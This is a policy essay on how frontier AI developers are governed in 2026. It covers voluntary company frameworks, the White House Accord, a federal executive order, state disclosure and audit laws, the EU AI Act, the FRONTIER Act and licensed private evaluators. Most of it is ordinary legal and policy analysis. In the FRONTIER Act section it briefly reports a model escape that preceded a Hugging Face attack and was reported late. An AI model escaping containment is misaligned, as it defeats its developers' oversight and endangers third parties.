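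It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security work. Nobody outside the company could have made these substantial changes.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. If it has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety case. But this applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It must also seek an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. By Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.2 was not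 such a model.

Anthropic recommends that models over this threshold have controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal use. But Anthropic's chief executive shares the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each company agreed to four layers of controls:

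1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to prevent it from hacking.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

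The Accord sets no deadline or penalty, although the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December. Business Standard notes that it also lacks a common government-appointed auditor and a single testing method. The auditors are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which apparently means as the company intended, so weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The four layers also include no duty to publish the auditor's findings or to stop a release if the auditor objects.

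Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so its force comes mainly from publicity. If a company ignored it, critics, customers and perhaps a court could point to the clear promise the company had broken. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

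The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Competitors that want to agree on a slower pace may therefore need the government's help.

The Accord resembles the voluntary commitments that President Joe Biden obtained in 2023, which also had no penalties. Seven companies signed in July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and eight more followed in September, including Nvidia. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased weights, report publicly on what their models could do and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

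The 2026 Accord leaves out marking and several other subjects, but it has more on training and on who is responsible inside each company. xAI joined this time, while Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, did not. The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Some states have since passed such laws, but Congress has not, so a promise companies make as a first step can remain the main federal arrangement for years.

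### The race to the top

Competition might encourage companies to weaken voluntary safeguards, but Amodei (2026) thinks it can also strengthen them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top", which means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

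Amodei's main example is recruitment. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

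Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but that its lead also pushes the whole field to move faster. He thinks a company that is behind can still start a race to the top, though with less influence.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly Amodei's experience, and he doesn't name the practices or count the companies that copied them. Some events fit his account. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, and OpenAI later matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. But the British government was also asking companies for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, so recruitment may have had little to do with the spread of frameworks. Competition for recruits should work best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can adopt easily. A job candidate can read a published framework but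 cannot easily tell whether a company rushed its internal tests.

Mowshowitz, in thezvi, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so encourages others to join that race as well as the race to the "top". He thinks Anthropic's idea of the "top" is still far too low, so the strategy would not be worthwhile even if every competitor reached it. Amodei concedes that a company can improve its rivals' practices from second place, which means the strategy gives it less reason to be first. Mowshowitz likes the effect on recruitment but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and that other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

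His objection depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If careful engineering and moderate caution are enough, as Amodei believes, spreading good practices could greatly reduce the danger. If nobody yet knows how to control much stronger systems, copying the safest company will not solve the problem, and the extra speed will make it worse.

Amodei points to Anthropic's sacrifices as evidence that its strategy is sincere. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports his examples, which include strict filtering of biological information, a delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, although he thinks other considerations forced several of them. In the same exchange, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for spending heavily on faster AI research and for commenting after the Accord that "you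 can't do safety from second place". That comment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that a race to the top can also work from behind. Anthropic's sacrifices show that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but not that its competitors will follow.

### A substitute for law or a first step

Trump comes closest to treating company practice as a substitute for new law. Mascellino reports that he has pushed back on calls for AI safety rules and said AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, said in response to the Accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the Accord as "mission accomplished". Even so, Trump signed a text that leaves room for later legislation, and his executive order set up the government's voluntary review of new models.

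Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That statement doesn't show whether he would accept the same duties if they were required by law.

Amodei regards the Accord as only "a start". In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants government agencies or licensed organisations to carry out mandatory testing, and he wants regulators to be able to block both releases and internal use. Anthropic similarly writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough.

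OpenAI has also called for international standards on evidence and safeguards, and it sees a role for CAISI, state laws and a federal framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. So neither of the two developers with the best-known safety frameworks claims that its framework is enough.

A company's support for legislation does not show how strict it wants the law to be. A draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin thought it set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. Amodei has since written that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

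## The case for government testing with power to block a model

Supporters of government testing want public officials to examine frontier models before release and to have the legal power to block dangerous ones. Most accept that companies should build the safeguards and run many of the tests, but they object to a company making the final decision about risks that fall mainly on other people. In late 2026, members of both American parties and the head of Anthropic were proposing laws that would give officials this power.

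### Why the government should have the last word

A model can harm people who have never used it. Criminals might use one to shut down a hospital's computers, and the patients would suffer. Unlike customers, these people never chose to accept the model's risks in return for its benefits. But they can vote, which gives an elected government a better claim than a company to decide how much risk they should bear. This argument applies only to harm to people other than the user, and American frontier AI laws have a similar limit. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, focuses on the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

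A company also has a commercial interest in reading its own test results favourably, and under an old legal principle, nobody should judge their own case. An independent auditor could solve part of this problem but cannot forbid a release unless the law gives it that power. Governments also hold secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that is useful for testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory reviews, argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

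Third, a rule that applies to every company removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Suppose two companies have similar models ready, proper testing takes 30 days, and a company that is alone on the market takes $50 million a day in sales from its rival. A company that tests while its rival doesn't will lose 30 × $50 million = $1.5 billion. If the law makes both test, they still lose a month of sales, and the public loses a month of use, but neither company gains on the other. Amodei makes a related point in his November essay. According to Infocom, a Greek technology news site, he thinks a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

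A national rule cannot bind every developer. If a Chinese developer could catch up during the 30 days, caution would still put American companies at a disadvantage. Amodei therefore also proposes blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access from China to data centres.

These are good reasons to give governments authority over the most serious risks, but a particular agency may still be unable to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and officials may use the power unfairly. Existing and proposed laws differ in how much they leave to officials' judgment.

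### The executive order of June 2026

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June gives the federal government an early look at some models but no power to stop them. It covers "covered frontier models", which are models with particularly advanced hacking abilities. The process has four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of secret tests, to measure a model's hacking abilities. Their deadline was 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).
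2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, consults other officials and decides whether a model is a covered frontier model.
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. Those partners then receive early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

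An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that some industry officials had wanted only 14. The final order also gave the Commerce Secretary a role that the draft did not. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that the text was otherwise nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

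Because the order rules out mandatory licensing and preclearance, a developer can decline the review or release its model after a worrying result. The review also looks mainly for hacking abilities, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Another law firm, Skadden, thinks the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

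Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models on it. It is harder to see why the White House did not publish its review framework after finishing it in August. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what officials do when a model performs alarmingly well.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

State laws give officials less power over a model, but developers have to obey them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of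 the risks from internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for safety frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a comparable law that also requires audits.

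Disclosure makes a company's promises enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, the company writes the framework, so it can comply with the law by making weak promises and keeping them. Neither California nor New York has to approve a model before its release. Disclosure gives journalists, researchers and legislators evidence, but acting on it takes time, so it does little to stop a model that is about to cause harm.

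### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also regulates models without requiring approval before release. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The EU AI Act has stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But it can release the model without waiting for the Commission to agree that the risks are acceptable.

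The European Commission can investigate a model, evaluate it, demand changes and have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. These powers are much stronger than those in the American state laws, though the Commission will mostly use them after release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

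European law also covers more kinds of harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills focus on weapons, serious crimes, cyberattacks and usually loss of control, while the EU adds dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, which helps if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

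### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill on frontier models in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), combines disclosure with an emergency power to stop a model. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the part about catastrophic risk, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party.

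The bill covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ a second. They would reach the threshold after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Developers would have more duties as they earned and spent more:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
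|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report by the time a model is released; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit; register; report on the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

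A large developer would have to register before it could build, release or operate a frontier model. To register, it would only have to pay a fee and provide information such as its address, owners and contact details. Unlike a safety licence, registration would not require an official to judge whether the company's models were safe. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, which is tiny for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

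The computing threshold has a weakness too, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" is much stronger. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the process would work as follows:

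1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents such a risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order that lasts for up to 45 days. It must explain the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing that there is enough evidence for the order.
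4. The Secretary can then make a written finding and issue a final order for up to 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined $10 million a day, and individuals who deliberately disobeyed one could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by making a close copy.

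In some ways, this is a large improvement on what happened to Anthropic in June. The government would have to give reasons and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. The bill would also prevent any federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, supports replacing improvised federal action with legislation, because the government has relied on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give companies no due process. But officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

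The protections for companies also have gaps. The Secretary who issued an order could conduct the hearing on it or choose who does, so the government would partly be judging its own case. A court could not review a provisional order until there was a final order, except on constitutional claims. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length would have ended before a judge could consider it.

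The bill leaves some doubt about when the Secretary could act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the Secretary could act because a risk exists now, even if any disaster is years away. A court might instead require the disaster itself to be close, which would make the Secretary's power much weaker.

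The power to stop a model is also narrower than the duty to report problems with it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed. A developer would therefore probably have to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack in July, but the Secretary could stop the model only after determining that it might contribute to a catastrophe. The 72 hours also begin only when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to reach that point in July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, responded to the attack by asking for new language on containing models.

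### Review before every release

The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model unless an official intervened. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would instead require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or deploying major changes. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

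The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. The developer would then generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the NSA missed the deadline. This protects companies from officials who delay a decision indefinitely, but a dangerous model could go on sale because the NSA had too few staff to finish testing it. If release instead had to wait for the agency's decision, the agency could block a model by doing nothing. A compromise would be to let the agency ask a court for more time when it has found evidence of danger.

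An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the Department of Energy do the testing. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Collecting these materials would make thorough testing easier, but it would also put the weights of several leading models in government hands, where a single theft could do enormous damage.

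### Amodei's five principles

The outline for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November covers training and internal use as well as release. It has five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the dangers of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out mandatory tests, and the government can block a model it considers unsafe.
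3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. **Speed limits on self-improvement.** A company waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can block training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

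The waiting period would limit how often a model could help build the next one. A company could go through this cycle at most about four times a year with a 90-day wait, or about six times with a 60-day wait, and fewer in practice because training also takes time. The wait would give evaluators some time with each model even if AI made the rest of the research extremely fast. But it would not limit how much more capable each new model was than the last, and four very large steps could be more dangerous than ten small ones. The fifth principle is therefore more important than the fourth, and it depends on thresholds that nobody has yet written into a bill.

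Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, which by the same calculation would allow up to 26 cycles a year. That is a much weaker limit than the 90-day wait Amodei wants in law. The difference is understandable, because a company that waited 90 days when its competitors did not would fall behind them.

Charlie Bullock, also of LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will work for them. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he says the company has so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing that promise by writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

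### Should federal law override state law?

Congress also has to decide what would happen to the state laws. The Constitution lets a federal law displace state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The federal law can set a ceiling, which prevents states from adopting stricter rules, or a floor, which displaces only weaker ones. For example, the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If that were a floor, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours, which a ceiling would prevent.

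Attempts to override state AI laws have a poor record. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can displace state laws in this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The White House has also used political pressure. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", and the bill died there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

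The Great American AI Act would have put a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said this would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected. Some Republicans in Congress did too, and Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

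The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers fewer subjects but has no three-year limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reports that concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of legislation the act would displace.

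This version would leave some developers with no rules on these subjects. The federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, but the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model. States therefore could not regulate a smaller model on these subjects, even if it turned out to be dangerous. A ceiling would be easier to defend if it covered only the developers that the federal law regulates.

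On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would remain in force. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The wording will matter because a state might define incidents more broadly than Congress but give companies longer to report them. To decide whether the state law is more protective, a court could compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time, and the two methods might give different answers. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring courts to compare the laws duty by duty.

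Technology companies want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warns that conflicting requirements are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

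The argument about cost is reasonable for AI laws in general, since states enacted 131 of them in 2025 by the association's count. It is weaker for frontier safety, because only a few states have such laws, the laws are similar, and the companies with the heaviest duties can afford lawyers. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, makes a better case for dividing the work. He told the same panel as Schruers that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. A strong federal law on catastrophic risk would give states less reason to write their own, but they have little reason to give up their power before Congress passes one.

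### The bills after the midterm elections

No frontier AI bill had become federal law by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. That bill and the Sanders and Casar bill will both have to be reintroduced in the new Congress if they do not pass by early January.

Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so with 56 seats Democrats will need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees. Overriding a Trump veto would require two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

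The president's support would therefore matter a great deal. His legislative framework of March 2026 opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI and called for overriding state laws that impose "undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). He is more likely to sign a bill that gives an existing department narrow powers than one that creates a new regulator. However, a federal floor would give up much of the preemption he wanted.

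States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. In Utah, Fiefia has won a seat in the state Senate and plans to bring back his bill. In Congress, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because they want to keep control of the subject.

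## The case for private evaluators licensed by the state

A middle option is for a government to decide how safe AI systems must be and license private organisations to check whether developers meet that standard. Supporters hope to combine the authority of an elected government with the skills of engineers whom governments struggle to hire. A private evaluator can offer high salaries and change its tests without waiting for a legislature. It would also lose its licence, and therefore its business, if officials found it was passing unsafe systems.

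Licensing private evaluators has some support in Washington. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed evaluators, and the companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors, although those auditors don't need a licence. The main weakness of most versions of the idea is that a company chooses and pays its own evaluators.

### How a regulatory market would work

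Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have worked out the idea in detail. They first proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry standards bodies have the technical knowledge, but relying on them lets private people make choices about risk that voters should control. Anthropic, where Clark works, would be one of the regulated companies, which is a reason to look closely at how much choice the proposal gives those companies.

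The system would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits, develop methods for achieving the outcome and apply for licences. The government examines whether their methods work.
3. The government requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company can choose among them and switch later.
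4. The regulator sets detailed requirements for its customers and monitors them. With the government's authorisation, it can also fine them.
5. The government audits the results. If a regulator's customers miss the target, the government can suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, since every licensed regulator must achieve the same outcome. A regulator that found a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour would win customers, which would give investors a reason to fund better testing technology. However, this works only if the government can tell when a regulator is falling short, because otherwise a regulator may be able to undercut its competitors by testing less carefully.

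In one example, about biological weapons, the government would announce a date after which every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would then judge licence applicants by whether their work "warrants high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to make certain toxins more easily. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and could replace this general principle with more specific requirements as they learned more. Officials would not have to write a detailed test into law before anyone knew which tests worked.

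Governments can judge private regulators by outcomes more easily for self-driving cars than for frontier AI. A city with thousands of self-driving cars soon has enough accidents to compare one regulator's customers with another's, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose one regulator's customers together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while another's have a 0.1% chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, for the first group and 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, for the second. The government could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which regulator was ten times better. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the system is meant to let them do without.

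Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical staff and money for oversight. They also see a risk that politicians would respond to a serious accident by taking over the detailed rules. They do not recommend the model for every use of AI.

A more distinctive advantage is that several countries could license the same regulator without agreeing on a common law. In one example from the proposal, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat different groups fairly. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one licensed in the markets it wants to enter. The United States and China could both use such a system while setting different goals, although each would have to trust a private body with sensitive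 information about its leading companies.

### The laws in California and Illinois

No American state has created a full regulatory market. Three laws from 2026 contain parts of one:

| Law | What it creates | Timetable | Does it make developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state designation for expert evaluators | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | A compulsory register of AI auditors | Registration required from 1 January 2029 | No |
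| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers | Audits required from 1 January 2028 | Yes |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both of his state's laws on 9 September. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency, a state department, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". To qualify, an AI auditor must show that it can assess a model's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation on grounds such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence.

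However, SB 813 does not set a level of safety that models must reach, and it explicitly makes hiring one of these organisations voluntary. It therefore works more like a professional qualification than a licence to regulate. Developers may benefit mainly in lawsuits over harm from AI systems, where an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Insurers and large customers might also start asking for such audits.

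An early version of the bill went much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have had the state's attorney general designate private certifying bodies for renewable three-year terms. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, because an undeserved certificate would have protected them as well as a deserved one. A later draft replaced this plan with a state commission, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as against state law. The final law dropped the commission and the advanced standard, and so lost the part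 that most resembled a target set by the government.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls for an AI system comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has them follow several rules on independence:

- An auditor must not have a financial or business relationship with the company that would be likely to impair its objectivity, but reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
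- It must not audit controls that it designed or operated itself.
- Its staff must not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.
- It must not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for the matters under audit.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets an auditor start work there the day after finishing, so the hope of a well-paid job could still make an auditor reluctant to write a harsh report.

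The auditor has to describe any important information or systems it could not examine, which should make it harder for a company to pass by restricting access. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, so neither the state nor the public will automatically see it. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme, even though that version did not involve the state in testing any models.

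Of the two states, only Illinois requires developers to have an audit. The requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, and companies that qualify later have 90 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must publish the audit reports with sensitive parts removed (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

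The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law. The Illinois statute requires a safety framework that covers matters such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors. As with California's disclosure law, a developer could comply by making weak promises and keeping them, and it can put its more ambitious promises in another document. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An audit of legal compliance might examine only the framework written for the law.

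### Evaluators inside the companies

A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 by early November. An auditor who came once a year might see neither model until after its release, and would then have to reconstruct from records how the company had trained them.

Embedded evaluators could solve this problem by working inside a company all year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that each frontier company give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models. It would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei considers this the most important step for verifying any promise to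 slow down, because outsiders cannot otherwise see how fast a company is moving. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI soon did the same.

Amodei reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says in thezvi that neither company has provided the full access it promised. He attributes the shortfall to intellectual property, because even a company with no misconduct to hide may have valuable research secrets that are expensive and inconvenient to protect from outsiders. He writes from outside the companies, so a statement from the evaluators would be stronger evidence. Still, the problem he describes is hard to avoid, because an evaluator with full access could carry one company's methods to another, but one limited to selected files may miss important evidence.

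Some restrictions on an evaluator's access to information would do little harm. An evaluator may not need the exact details of a new training method to check whether the company monitored the model during training. But the evaluator, not the company, should decide which information is relevant, or should at least be free to tell the public when the company refuses to share something.

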